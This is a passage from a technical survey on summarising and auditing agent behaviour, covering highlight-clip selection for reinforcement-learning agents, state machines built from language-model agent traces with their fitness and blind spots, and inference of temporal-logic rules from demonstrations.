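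Participants chose the better player in each of three pairs of agents. They also picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, such as power pills or ghosts, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones.

| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of player | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
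| Average score for objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people learned almost nothing from random clips about which agent was better. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, but they significantly improved the choice of agent only without maps. The maps had no significant effect on either task. People who saw maps with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips described the agents' strategies somewhat better, scoring 2.13 instead of 1.50, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

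One reason for the weak results is that people hardly used the maps. Fewer than a third of participants' explanations mentioned the green areas. In pilot studies, some people took scattered attention as a sign that an agent was considering more information, when it actually hadn't learned where to look. The maps also barely distinguished between actions, so a map could show that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man, but not why the agent went left instead of right.

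### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had a similar idea to HIGHLIGHTS but a different use in mind. They wanted to help a person supervising a robot decide when to take over. They define a *critical state* as one in which the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all the others, and give two ways to find such states:

H(π(·|s)) < t

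maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t

The first uses the *entropy* H of the agent's action probabilities, which is low when the agent nearly always does the same thing. The second uses the best-minus-average score from the table above. In both, the user sets the threshold t.

The entropy version needs no Q-values, but it fails if the agent is nearly deterministic, because then every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents to act as randomly as they could without losing much reward, so that an agent would act predictably only when its choice of action mattered. They still found the Q-value version more reliable, because an agent can learn to appear random. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands, an agent can vary its commands above the cap without changing how the car steers.

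In their main study, they trained two policies to steer a simulated car on a motorway. One crashed about once every 700 steps and the other about once every 640, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. From 10,000 recorded steps of each policy, they took the 10% with the highest scores, grouped them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each cluster.

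Sixty people saw critical states, random states or a one-minute recording, then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They also rated the better policy higher on trust, but not significantly. Critical states made people more willing to leave either policy in control, so even the worse policy's summary may have reassured them.

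### Frequent, uncertain and unfavourable moments

A high score for importance is only one reason to show a moment. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for four kinds of information in an agent's history:

- **Frequency:** the situations the agent met most and least often.
- **Certainty:** the situations in which it nearly always did the same thing, and those in which it did many different things.
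- **Value:** situations at least as good, or at least as bad, as everything that can come next, by the agent's own estimate.
- **Sequences:** the most likely path from a bad situation to a good one.

They measure certainty by the *evenness* of the agent's actions:

ξ(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) / ln N

where π(a|s) is the share of visits to state s in which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. With four actions, evenness is 0 if the agent always does the same thing, 0.5 if it divides its choices equally between two actions and 1 if it uses all four equally. The critical states of Huang and colleagues lie at the low end of such a scale. The high end is useful too, because it can reveal where an agent needs more training.

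They tested their method on Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. One agent played well, reaching level 4.6 on average. Another saw cars from too far away and reached level 2.0. A third was penalized 10,000 for drowning, instead of the usual 200, and never got past level 1. In 2,000 test games it never drowned, but cars hit it 3,604 times and it ran out of moves 2,396 times.

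People who watched only favourable or only unfavourable moments tended to form wrong expectations of an agent. Clips of frequent and infrequent situations gave viewers a correct idea of its general ability, and the sequences gave a short but accurate picture of its strategy. A summary with only one type of moment is therefore risky, even if the moments are well chosen.

Counting visits requires no Q-values, so the frequency method also works on recordings of a human teacher. But the same state has to come up more than once. The Frogger agents only perceived which of six things lay in each of four directions, which allows at most 6⁴ = 1,296 states. An agent that sees raw camera images may never meet the same state twice, so similar states have to be grouped before counting.

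### Clips from which a viewer can work out the policy

Another approach treats the summary as a lesson. A program models how the viewer learns from examples and picks the clips that would teach the most, an approach known as *machine teaching*. In one version that Sequeira and Gervasio describe, which comes from a separate project by Huang and others, the viewer tries to work out the agent's reward. We can write a simple form of this inference with Bayes' rule:

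P(R | clip) = P(clip | R) P(R) / Σ_R′ P(clip | R′) P(R′)

Here R is a possible reward, and the sum runs over all the rewards the viewer is considering. Suppose the viewer thinks the kitchen arm's goal is either to finish quickly or to stay well clear of the jug, and gives each a probability of 0.5. A clip with the jug far away is equally likely under both goals, so it doesn't change these probabilities. In another clip, the arm makes a wide detour around the jug. If this detour has a probability of 0.1 under the first goal and 0.8 under the second, the viewer's belief in the second rises to 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. The program would choose the second clip, even if the Q-values in it are close together.

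Other versions model the viewer as an imitation learner. Huber and colleagues' summary of tests of both versions reports that people predict an agent's actions better when the clips suit how those viewers generalise, which may differ between settings.

This approach comes closest to the purpose of a summary because it is based on what a person would learn from the clips. But it depends on a model of the viewer, and if that model is wrong, the viewer can learn the wrong thing. Huber and colleagues chose HIGHLIGHTS-DIV partly because it requires no assumptions about how people reason. As a result, its formula can't measure whether a clip will teach the viewer anything new.

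### Scoring whole runs

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, use the Q-value gap to rank whole runs. They multiply the gap at each step by a measure of closeness to the goal and take the average over the run:

I(run) = (1/n) · Σₛ [ maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a) ] · | V(s) / V(s_final) |

where n is the number of steps and V(s) is the return the agent expects from state s. From the highest-ranked runs they pick the one with the best outcome. They then go back to each step of that run, forbid the action the agent took and let it continue from there. If all the alternatives turn out worse, the viewer has a reason to think the agent chose well.

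The ranking was tested on good and bad runs collected throughout training. In a lunar landing game, the five runs with the highest average gap all reached the 1,000-step time limit and averaged 117 points. After adding the closeness term, the top five averaged 207 points and 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the same change shortened the top runs only from 70.0 steps to 68.8.

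These results show that the formula can find successful runs, but a user could find them more easily by sorting the runs by reward. The closeness term also doesn't always measure closeness. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point at each step, so values are negative and rise towards zero as it nears its goal. The ratio as written is therefore larger when the agent is farther from the goal.

Averaging can also hide the moments that HIGHLIGHTS selects. Without the closeness term, a run of 100 steps with one gap of 100 and 99 gaps of 1 averages 1.99, so it would rank below a run in which every gap is 2. The more useful part of the method is going back and trying other actions, because this tests the agent's choices against what happens next.

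### What a poor agent leaves out

Most of these methods use the agent's own estimates to choose what to show. Suppose the kitchen arm has never dropped a cup in training, and gives both carrying on and opening the gripper a Q-value of 0.95 when the cup is over the edge. The gap between the two values is 0, so HIGHLIGHTS skips this moment even if the arm then drops the cup. Summaries therefore show an agent's failures less reliably when its estimates are less accurate.

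A badly designed reward can cause the same problem. The frog with the huge penalty for drowning probably has its widest Q-value gaps beside the river. HIGHLIGHTS might then show the frog staying out of the water and leave out the road, where cars keep hitting it.

Amir and Amir raise this objection themselves. In their first experiment, participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the simpler methods only for the best agent. They suggest that the weaker agents had either fewer skills to show or less accurate Q-values. But a weak agent's summary can still show its weakness. For example, the diverse clips of the 200-game agent showed it being eaten.

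Huang and colleagues propose that viewers look for situations missing from an agent's critical states. If a car's critical states include no red lights, the car may not have learned to stop at them. To test whether people notice such gaps, the researchers gave 72 participants hand-made sets of critical states from Pong, some with a planted error. Trust didn't fall significantly when a set left out balls coming from above, but it clearly fell when a set showed a wrong move. Missing situations are hard to notice, especially for someone who doesn't know the task well enough to list what should be there.

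Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that the choice of moments doesn't depend on one agent's blind spots. This works if the other agents assess the situation better, but agents with the same training may share the same blind spots. Comparing two agents can also help. Saulières describes a 2022 method by Amitai and Amir that selects important states using the difference in performance between two policies. It is one of only two comparison methods among the 29 works on policy summaries in his survey.

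Clifford and colleagues' procedure for trying other actions suggests a stronger check than comparing the agent's own value estimates. In each state, one can try every action in the simulator, let the agent continue, and measure the gap between the actual results. This would find the dropped cup regardless of the agent's estimates. The check takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 states with nine actions each need 90,000 further runs, and it requires a score that reflects what people want. For the frog, that score would be the number of completed levels instead of the faulty reward.

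A cheaper check is to look for moments at which the agent's prediction was badly wrong. The *Bellman error* measures this by comparing the Q-value of an action with the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of the next action:

| Q(s, a) − ( r + γQ(s′, a′) ) |

If the predicted chance of success is 95% just before the arm opens its gripper and the cup falls to the floor, the prediction error is large. Clifford and colleagues tried using this error to find good runs, but in the landing game it did no better than the plain gap. It may be better for finding bad moments, although it can miss a mistake if the predicted chance of success stays high afterwards.

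Random clips are a useful addition because the agent's estimates don't affect which ones are chosen. One or two beside the highlights would give the viewer some idea of ordinary behaviour. But even random clips can't show a situation that never arose in the recorded runs.

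## Turning runs into named steps and state machines

A *state machine* is a diagram that shows how an agent usually gets from one situation to the next, which clips of a few moments leave out. Boxes stand for situations and arrows show which step can follow which, so a thousand runs can fit on one page. To draw one, you first have to convert the recordings into sequences of named steps, such as "open drawer, grasp cup, place cup, close drawer", and the choice of steps limits what the diagram can show.

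### Cutting robot motion into steps

A robot's recording is a continuous stream of numbers with no marks between steps. The simplest way to separate them is to cut wherever the arm nearly stops. Sutanto, Rombach and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning of Feedback Models for Reactive Behaviors*, consider this good enough for a few demonstrations if someone checks the results. With many demonstrations it becomes tedious, because one speed threshold has to suit every noisy recording. Suppose the kitchen arm slows to 1 centimetre per second at the grasp in most runs, but only to 3 in its fastest run. A threshold of 2 misses the fast grasp. Raising it to 4 catches that grasp but also adds a false boundary to run 5 if the arm crept behind the jug at 3.5.

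*Change-point detection* needs no fixed speed. It looks for cuts that divide the recording into stretches that are each easy to describe. A simple version minimises

Σ (xₜ − mean of its segment)² + β · (number of cuts)

For speeds of 10, 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2, the mean without a cut is 6 and the squared errors add up to 96. A cut in the middle reduces the errors to zero but adds a penalty of β, so the algorithm makes the cut if β is below 96. Raising β gives fewer, longer steps.

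A hidden Markov model, which Kumra and Sahin used to find stages in guided movements, can also split runs into steps. The fitted model gives the most probable stage at each moment, and a step ends where that stage changes. The same stage gets the same symbol in every run, whereas segments from the other two methods still have to be grouped and named. Another option is to mark the boundaries in one run and use DTW to transfer them to the others. Noise can produce wrong matches, so Sutanto and colleagues combine DTW with a weighted least-squares fit.

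*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) looks for sub-goals rather than boundaries between steps. It assumes that sub-goals are situations that come up often in demonstrations, such as a red block standing in its final position. A clustering algorithm finds these situations, and the method discards any cluster that includes the start of a demonstration. Each remaining cluster becomes a symbol with a centre and a radius. The method records the symbol when a run comes within the radius, at most once per run. The symbols are easy to interpret, but if an arm always pauses at the same spot, the method could wrongly label that spot a sub-goal.

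### Labelling the steps of language-model agents

A language-model agent's record already consists of separate steps, so they only need labels. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) labels each step with the name of the tool if there is one, and otherwise with an action tag or the first word of a command. If none of these exists, the label is the sender and type of the message, such as "user: text". In systems that send the model different instructions at different stages, steps can also be grouped by those instructions, as in *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026).

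Tool names can hide a lot. An agent that opens one file to find a bug and another to check its repair has called the same tool twice. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system for labelling millions of steps by their content. It offers three ways to do this:

- **Text patterns** assign a step to a category if its text matches a search expression. They need no model calls, but steps that match nothing stay unlabelled.
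- **Embedding clusters** group steps whose embeddings are close together, and every step goes to the nearest cluster. A language model names each cluster from a sample.
- **Decision models** choose among written definitions, including "none of these", and return probabilities instead of text. They cost less than a model that writes an answer, but Dar still calls this part experimental.

A pattern meant to find "the input is sanitised" also matches a sentence explaining that the sanitising is inadequate. A decision model would probably classify that sentence correctly, but someone must first know which categories to define. Clustering needs no predefined categories, but it may group steps by something other than behaviour.

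Dar's main example shows this last problem. Four agents judged 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws, producing 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps. Dar first used text patterns to sort the steps into 29 kinds by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. Dar then sorted the same steps by tool and clustered their embeddings within each tool. The 36 resulting groups differed mainly in what the code was about, such as database queries or web forms.

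The diagrams built from each set of labels showed something the other could not. The subject labels showed that all four agents judged some kinds of warning, including those about network security, correctly only about a quarter of the time. The behaviour labels showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to follow one attempt at error recovery with another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 often consulted a tool of known vulnerability patterns just before deciding.

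### Coarse and fine labels

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) sorts more than 20 tools into four coarse categories: exploring (X), executing (E), planning (P) and verifying (V). The data come from 347 runs of Deng's own product, DunCrew, totalling 3,015 steps. An E step was followed by another E 68.0% of the time and by a V only 2.1% of the time. Looking for any single tool's name would not have revealed this pattern, because an agent can verify its work by running tests, compiling a program or rereading a file.

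The percentage would change under a different definition of V, however. Reading a file counts as verification only if the agent has recently written to it. Retrying a tool straight after an error also counts, although many people would call that repair.

Deng also found that runs containing the pattern P-X-P succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all runs. The interpretation is that the agent plans, explores and then has to plan again. But only 42 runs contained the pattern, and Deng compared many patterns, so one of them could cross the usual significance threshold by chance. The letters also don't show what the agent was exploring, so finding out why it planned again requires the recordings.

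Cho and colleagues drew the runs of an airline's customer-service agent as state machines at two levels of detail. With five labels for who sent a message and what type it was, the machine has six states and two clear loops. In one loop the agent calls a tool and reads the result, and in the other it talks with the customer. With 17 labels the machine has 18 states, and "call a tool" splits into steps such as looking up a reservation and searching for flights. Someone checking whether the agent looks up a reservation before changing it needs the more detailed version.

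Even tool names can be too coarse as labels for steps. Dar reports a case in which a cluster of steps with the result "nothing found" led users to a broken search tool, which wrongly reported no matches for valid search patterns. The agents adapted and often finished their tasks anyway. If those steps had all been labelled "search", the state machine would have shown only that the agents searched a lot. This is an anecdote from the system's own users, but it shows why a label may need to include the result of a step as well as the action.

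### Building the machine

Once runs are sequences of labels, the method of Cho and colleagues has three stages.

1. Put all the runs into a *prefix tree*. Runs share a branch for as long as they begin in the same way, and split where they first differ.
2. Merge all the points in the tree that follow the same label. Every point just after a "search" becomes one state, called "search".
3. Delete any transition that occurred only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

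Merging produces loops. In the run (search, edit, search, execute), the tree has two separate points after a search. Merging combines them into one state, with an arrow to "edit" and another coming back.

Counting how often each transition occurred gives its probability:

P(a | q) = C(q, a) / Σ_b C(q, b)

where C(q, a) is the number of times label a came next in state q. For predictions, Cho and colleagues add 1 to each count so that no step has a probability of zero.

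The result always has one state per label plus a starting state, so 24 labels give 25 states regardless of the number of runs. In business software this diagram is called a *directly-follows graph*, because it records which activities directly follow which. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is classical. Its predictions of the next step are almost identical to those from a table of how often one label follows another.

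### Replay fitness on twelve datasets

To check the machine against a run, one starts in the first state and follows the arrows. *Replay fitness* is the share of steps for which there is an arrow:

fitness = k / T

where T is the number of steps in the run and k is the number of steps the machine allows. The fitness of a whole collection is the average over its runs.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets, including runs from agents that repair software, browse websites, operate desktop programs and answer customers. They built each machine from 80% of the runs and replayed the other 20% on it. The machines had 7 to 43 states, and their average fitness on the held-out runs was at least 0.997.

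They also ran several older learners on the same data. Alergia merges states if a statistical test finds no difference in what follows them. k-Tails merges states if their next k steps are the same. RPNI normally uses examples of forbidden runs to decide which merges are safe. Each cell gives the number of states, then the fitness on new runs.

| Dataset | Last-label machine | Alergia | k-Tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
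|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software repair) | 25 / 0.999 | 35 / 0.999 | 333 / 0.971 | 59,510 / 0.646 |
| WebArena (websites) | 25 / 1.000 | 149 / 1.000 | 164 / 1.000 | 382 / 1.000 |
| AgentNet (desktop programs) | 25 / 1.000 | 45 / 1.000 | 1,544 / 0.861 | 62,495 / 0.742 |
| tau2-bench telecom (phone support) | 43 / 1.000 | 75 / 0.999 | timed out | 63,897 / 0.491 |
| GUI-Odyssey (mobile apps) | 7 / 1.000 | 24 / 0.999 | 803 / 0.969 | 21,255 / 0.929 |

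Alergia is a fairer comparison for the paper's machines than RPNI because it needs only recorded runs. It reached practically the same fitness as the paper's machines with 1.0 to 6.0 times as many states. The paper emphasises that its machines are up to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's, but this isn't very informative. RPNI had no forbidden runs to learn from, so it left the prefix tree almost unmerged, and in most cases it also ran out of time.

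We can't learn much about the agents from the range of 7 to 43 states either, since it simply follows from the datasets having 6 to 42 labels. The same is true of the finding that the number of states never changed when the researchers divided the data differently.

High fitness is also easy to get. EDSM, another learner that normally needs forbidden runs, scored a perfect 1.000 by merging everything into a single state that allows any step at any time. Coarser labels make high fitness easier to get too. So fitness should be paired with a test of whether the machine rules anything out.

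Cho and colleagues replayed real runs with their steps in random order, and the state machines rejected at least 99.9% of them in the datasets they tested. The machines are less strict than this figure suggests, because they reject a run if the arrow between any two neighbouring steps is missing. SWE-agent runs average 87 steps, so a machine that allowed 90% of all pairs of neighbouring steps would still accept only about 0.9⁸⁶ of random runs, or one in 8,600.

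Small changes are harder to detect. When the researchers removed one step from runs of the telecom agent, the state machine rejected only 61% of the altered runs. An auditor would see the same kind of gap if an agent skipped a check.

### An unauthorised write with perfect fitness

Suppose an agent handles confidential files, and its record contains 500 runs of (authorise, read, write) and 500 of (browse, read, stop). In the first kind of run, the agent gets permission and then edits a file. In the second, it browses and reads without editing anything.

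The prefix tree keeps the two kinds apart. It has seven points, including one for "authorise, then read" and another for "browse, then read". But both follow the label "read", so the second stage merges them. The finished machine has six states and these transitions:

| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| start | authorise | 500 |
| start | browse | 500 |
| authorise | read | 500 |
| browse | read | 500 |
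| read | write | 500 |
| read | stop | 500 |

The machine has an arrow for every step of the run (browse, read, write), in which the agent edits a file without permission. The run's fitness is therefore 3/3, although no such run ever occurred. Its probability is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the authorised version's. The machine does not record how a run reached "read".

One could define each state by the last two labels, which would separate "authorise, read" from "browse, read". But if the agent summarises the file before editing it, the permission is three steps back and the state no longer includes it. Longer histories also create many more states. With 24 labels there are 576 possible pairs and 13,824 possible triples, most of which would occur rarely or never.

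Measurements of average predictability can hide the few steps that depend on something much earlier in a run. In Dar's data, uncertainty about an agent's next behaviour was about 4.2 bits, roughly equivalent to a choice among 18 equally likely options. Knowing the current behaviour reduced it to 3.3 bits, or about 10 options. Knowing the previous one as well reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. The current behaviour is therefore enough to picture typical behaviour, but an average over 87,140 steps would hardly change if a few writes depended on a permission given much earlier.

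Baert and colleagues instead define a state as the set of sub-goals completed so far, which does handle this example. When people build a tower with a green block on top of a red and a yellow one, some place the red block first and others the yellow. Both orders lead to the state {red, yellow}, and green comes next. For the file agent, {browse, read} and {authorise, read} would be separate states, and only the second would have an arrow to "write".

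A set of sub-goals can't show repetition, because each one counts only once. An agent that edits and tests a program forty times would look the same as one that does so once. The method suits assembly tasks, in which each part goes on once, better than open-ended work. For a single requirement such as "no write without an earlier authorisation", a rule relating distant steps is simpler than a bigger state machine.

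### Why recordings alone don't identify the machine

No learner can fully solve this problem from recorded runs alone. Cho and colleagues cite Gold's 1967 result that examples of what a system does are generally not enough to identify the system, even if the supply is unlimited.

Suppose an agent's runs consist of a search followed by some number of edits, and the longest run so far has ten edits. The agent might have a limit of ten, or it might have none. If the learner wrongly assumes there is no limit, no recorded run will ever contradict it. If it always takes the longest run so far as the limit, it will have to keep revising its answer when there is no limit. Once enough different limits are possible, no policy gets every case right.

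An example of a forbidden run, such as a record of the system blocking an eleventh edit, would settle the question. Recordings of normal operation rarely include one, but the agent's code may state the limit, or one can try the eleventh edit in a test environment. Otherwise, the learner has to make an assumption. The last-label method assumes that what can follow a step depends only on that step, but this is false for the file agent.

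The machine therefore summarises the recorded runs. An arrow from one step to another means that the second followed the first at least twice, or was the only recorded way to continue. An arrow may be missing only because there were too few runs.

### Transitions that occurred once

The third stage of the construction removes one-off transitions to keep noise out of the diagram, but those transitions may be the most interesting part of the data for an auditor.

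Suppose the file agent also has one run of (browse, read, delete). The transition from "read" to "delete" occurred only once, and "read" has other outgoing transitions, so the algorithm removes this one. It never removes states, so the diagram still contains a box for "delete", but no arrow leads to it. The fitness of that run is 2/3, and the average over all 1,001 runs is 0.9997, which rounds to 1.000. Someone who looked only at the average would have no reason to suspect that the agent had deleted a file.

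This is easy to fix. The program can list the removed transitions beside the diagram, each with a link to the run where it occurred. Most will probably be harmless digressions, but a person can read through a short list of them.

### Predicting which runs fail

If failing runs leave the usual paths, a state machine should help find them. Cho and colleagues tested this on nine datasets whose runs are marked as successes or failures. They report *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

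Replay fitness alone scored about 0.50, which makes sense because nearly every run has a fitness close to 1. A run can stop at any state without losing fitness, so an agent that gives up halfway gets the same fitness as one that finishes.

The researchers then gave a classifier much more information, including how often each run visited each state, how long the messages in that state were, how often errors occurred, and how improbable the transitions were. Across the eight datasets of real runs, the classifier's AUROC on new runs ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. It was highest for the telecom agent's runs and 0.80 for SWE-agent's.

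It is less clear how much of this comes from the state machine. A state is just the last label, so we can count visits to "edit" without a graph by counting the agent's edits. When the researchers trained an ordinary neural network on label counts, run length and the variety of labels, it averaged 0.962 on the telecom data, compared with 0.969 for the same kind of network trained on information from the states. The difference was larger on AgentNet, where the scores were 0.878 and 0.920. Sorting errors and message lengths by the step where they occur does seem to help, but good predictions don't prove that the diagram captures why runs fail.

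The paper also describes a simple monitor that flags runs that are stuck in a loop. On SWE-agent, it flagged 95.5% of the failures, on average about a third of the way through the run, and 85.9% of its warnings were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would be correct nearly as often and miss no failures, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. At about that point in a run, the features had an AUROC of only 0.66.

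Loops in a diagram also need careful interpretation. Failed SWE-agent runs looped back 54.8 times on average and successful ones 25.3 times, which is consistent with an agent getting stuck on an edit. On WebArena, successful runs looped back more often than failed ones, 9.9 times compared with 6.4, perhaps because finding something on a large website takes some exploring.

Separate diagrams for successes and failures can also mislead when one group has more or longer runs. The machine built from successful SWE-agent runs has 9 states and the one built from failures has 25. The paper describes the successes as focused work and the failures as chaotic exploration, but there were about five times as many failures and they were longer, so rare labels had far more chances to appear. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of runs of similar length.

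A complete diagram may also contain more than its reader can use. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to predict the next step of a retail customer-service agent. It was right 27.6% of the time with only the run so far, 52.2% with the whole state machine, and 65.1% with just the likely continuations from the current state. They used this dataset to choose the format, so the last figure is somewhat inflated, and the test didn't involve people. Still, the result suggests showing a large machine one part at a time.

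### Graphs built from a policy's states

The state machines so far are built from the names of actions or sub-goals. For a trained policy, one can also build a graph from the situations in which it acts. In the kitchen example, this graph can split the single state "carry cup" into "holding the cup, path clear" and "holding the cup, jug ahead", and show what the arm does in each.

Topin and Veloso introduced *abstract policy graphs* for this purpose in 2019. Their method takes recorded transitions, the features that describe each state, and the policy's estimates of future return. It groups states that differ only in features with little effect on the estimated return. If the colour of the cup makes no difference, states with red and blue cups go in the same group. Each group becomes a box in the graph, and each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one group to another. A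 reader can follow the arrows to see what the agent is likely to do several steps later, which an explanation of a single action doesn't show.

*CAPS* (McCalmon et al., 2022) makes such graphs easier to read. It divides the states with a decision tree, and the user can choose between a small, simple graph and a larger, more accurate one. People who know the task supply yes-or-no statements such as "the cup is held". The program uses these to describe each box in English, so a reader sees "cup held and jug ahead" instead of a range of joint angles.

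Some policies have a memory, so what they do depends on more than the current situation. In a *recurrent* network, the memory is a list of numbers that the network updates at each step. In 2018, Koul, Greydanus and Fern showed how to turn such a network into a state machine. They trained small networks to compress the memory and the observations into a few discrete codes, inserted those networks into the policy, and recorded which code followed which. Each memory code became a state with an action attached. For a policy that played Pong perfectly, three memory states and ten kinds of observation were enough.

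A machine of this kind could handle the file example. If a recurrent policy keeps track of whether it has permission, "authorised" and "not authorised" should get different codes, however long ago the permission was given. But the method needs access to the network's internals and a memory that compresses well. A language-model agent mostly keeps its history as text that it rereads at each step, so there is no small list of numbers to convert.

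Graphs of situations can still merge situations that lead to different outcomes. Suppose the kitchen arm holds the cup firmly half the time and by the rim the other half. The cup always ends up in the drawer when the grip is firm and on the floor when the arm holds the rim. If the features don't include the grip, both situations share the box "holding cup", with arrows to "placed" and "dropped" that each have a probability of 0.5. A reader would conclude that the arm drops cups at random. Looking at the runs behind each arrow would reveal the difference in grip, and adding the grip to the features would split the box in two.

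## Writing temporal patterns as logical rules

A logical rule such as "no write before authorise" can exclude the unauthorised write that the file agent's state machine allowed, and a program can check any run against the rule.

### Always, eventually and until

The usual language for such rules is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977. It starts from *propositions*, statements that are true or false at each step of a run, such as "the drawer is open". Temporal operators specify when a proposition must be true. In the table, ¬ means "not".

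| Formula | Meaning | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always: p holds now and at every later step | G ¬(arm touches jug) |
| F p | eventually: p holds now or at some later step | F (drawer closed) |
| X p | next: p holds at the next step | X (drawer open) |
| p U q | until: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬(cup placed) U (drawer open) |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step.

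An obvious way to write the file agent's rule is ¬write U authorise. This accepts (authorise, read, write), but it rejects the harmless run (browse, read, stop), because "until" requires its second event to happen and this run contains no authorisation. The rule therefore needs a separate case for runs without a write:

G ¬write ∨ (¬write U authorise)

where ∨ means "or".

| Run | G ¬write | ¬write U authorise | Whole rule |
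|---|---|---|---|
| authorise, read, write | false | true | accepted |
| browse, read, stop | true | false | accepted |
| browse, read, write | false | false | rejected |

The formula accepts both kinds of run that occurred and rejects the one that never did. It also accepts (authorise, read, summarise, write), because the permission can come any number of steps before the write.

*Signal temporal logic* extends LTL to measured quantities, using thresholds and time windows. Suppose d(t) is the distance in centimetres between the kitchen arm's gripper and the jug. The rule that the gripper stays more than 5 centimetres away for the first 20 seconds is

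G_[0,20] ( d(t) > 5 )

Each run gets a yes or no and a *robustness score*, which measures how far the run is from the boundary between satisfying the rule and breaking it. For an "always" rule, the score is the smallest margin in the window, here the minimum of d(t) − 5. For an "eventually" rule, it is the largest margin. A run whose closest distance to the jug is 8 centimetres scores 3, and one whose closest distance is 4 centimetres scores −1. Sorting runs by score shows which ones nearly broke the rule, which a list of passes and failures would not. But the score depends on a single moment, so a run that passes close to the jug once can score the same as one that stays close throughout.

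In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) used robustness to rank demonstrations against rules that people had written. In one example on a 6 × 6 grid, a path has to reach a goal within nine steps and stay at least one cell away from forbidden cells. One demonstrated path reaches the goal in time but breaks the second rule by crossing a forbidden cell. Because a margin in centimetres isn't comparable with a margin in degrees, Puranic and colleagues suggest bringing the scores for different rules into similar ranges before adding them.

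### Why good runs don't determine a rule

People can write rules by hand only if they already know what to look for. Otherwise, a program has to infer the rules from recorded runs, which usually show what the agent did but not what it would never do.

In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022), Roy, Gaglione and colleagues describe two useless formulas that always fit such data. One is "true", which allows any run. The other lists exactly the runs seen, which for the file agent would be "either authorise, then read, then write; or browse, then read, then stop". It correctly rejects the unauthorised write, but it also rejects an authorised agent that reads two files before writing.

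Many other formulas lie between these extremes. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a run in which p is true at all three steps. "Always p", "eventually p" and "p for the first three steps" all fit it. If p becomes false at a fourth step, only "always p" fails. More good runs may eliminate some formulas, but Gold's result means that they can't in general identify the correct one.

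Roy and colleagues look for tight rules of limited length. The user sets a maximum size for the formula, measured by its number of distinct parts. Within that limit, the program looks for a formula that fits every recorded run and has no tighter alternative that also fits them. One formula is tighter than another if it allows only some of the runs the other allows, and no others. This preference excludes the formula "true", which allows every run, whenever a tighter candidate exists. A low enough size limit excludes a formula that just lists the recorded runs.

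The search starts from the formula "true". A solver proposes another formula that fits the runs, and the program keeps it if it is tighter than the current one. Otherwise, the program generates an artificial forbidden run that rules out the proposal, then tries again. This method was on average about three times as fast as a version that relied only on artificial runs.

Several formulas can meet these conditions, but the program returns only one. Both kinds of file-agent run satisfy "no write before authorise", and both also satisfy X read, "the second step is a read". X read allows the unauthorised write but forbids (authorise, write), while "no write before authorise" does the opposite. Neither formula is tighter than the other, so tightness is no reason to prefer the rule an auditor would care about.

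### Bayesian inference over templates

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, restrict the search to three kinds of clause:

- **Always:** a condition holds throughout, such as "the hand stays away from the vase".
- **Eventually:** a subtask gets done if it is required.
- **Order:** one subtask isn't completed until another has been.

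A complete rule joins any number of these clauses with "and". Inference selects which clauses to include and produces a set of candidate rules, each with a probability. The starting probabilities, or *prior*, include each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. For the order clauses, the prior has three versions, which use one fixed sequence of all subtasks, several independent chains, or branching trees.

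The *likelihood*, the probability of the runs under a given rule, favours tight rules. A rule with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false, and a run satisfies the rule only if all the clauses are true. If two rules with N₁ and N₂ clauses both fit a run, the ratio of their likelihoods is

P(run | rule 1) / P(run | rule 2) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂

Each extra clause that a run satisfies therefore doubles the rule's likelihood. After ten such runs, one extra clause multiplies the likelihood by 1,024. A run that breaks the rule gets a very low probability, so a rule with an unnecessary clause should have a lower likelihood than the same rule without it once enough runs break that clause.

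The researchers tested whether this preference matters by simulating an agent that visits four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The most probable rules tended to be simple and uninformative when the likelihood ignored the number of clauses. The likelihood that favoured tight rules was better at recovering the complete rule.

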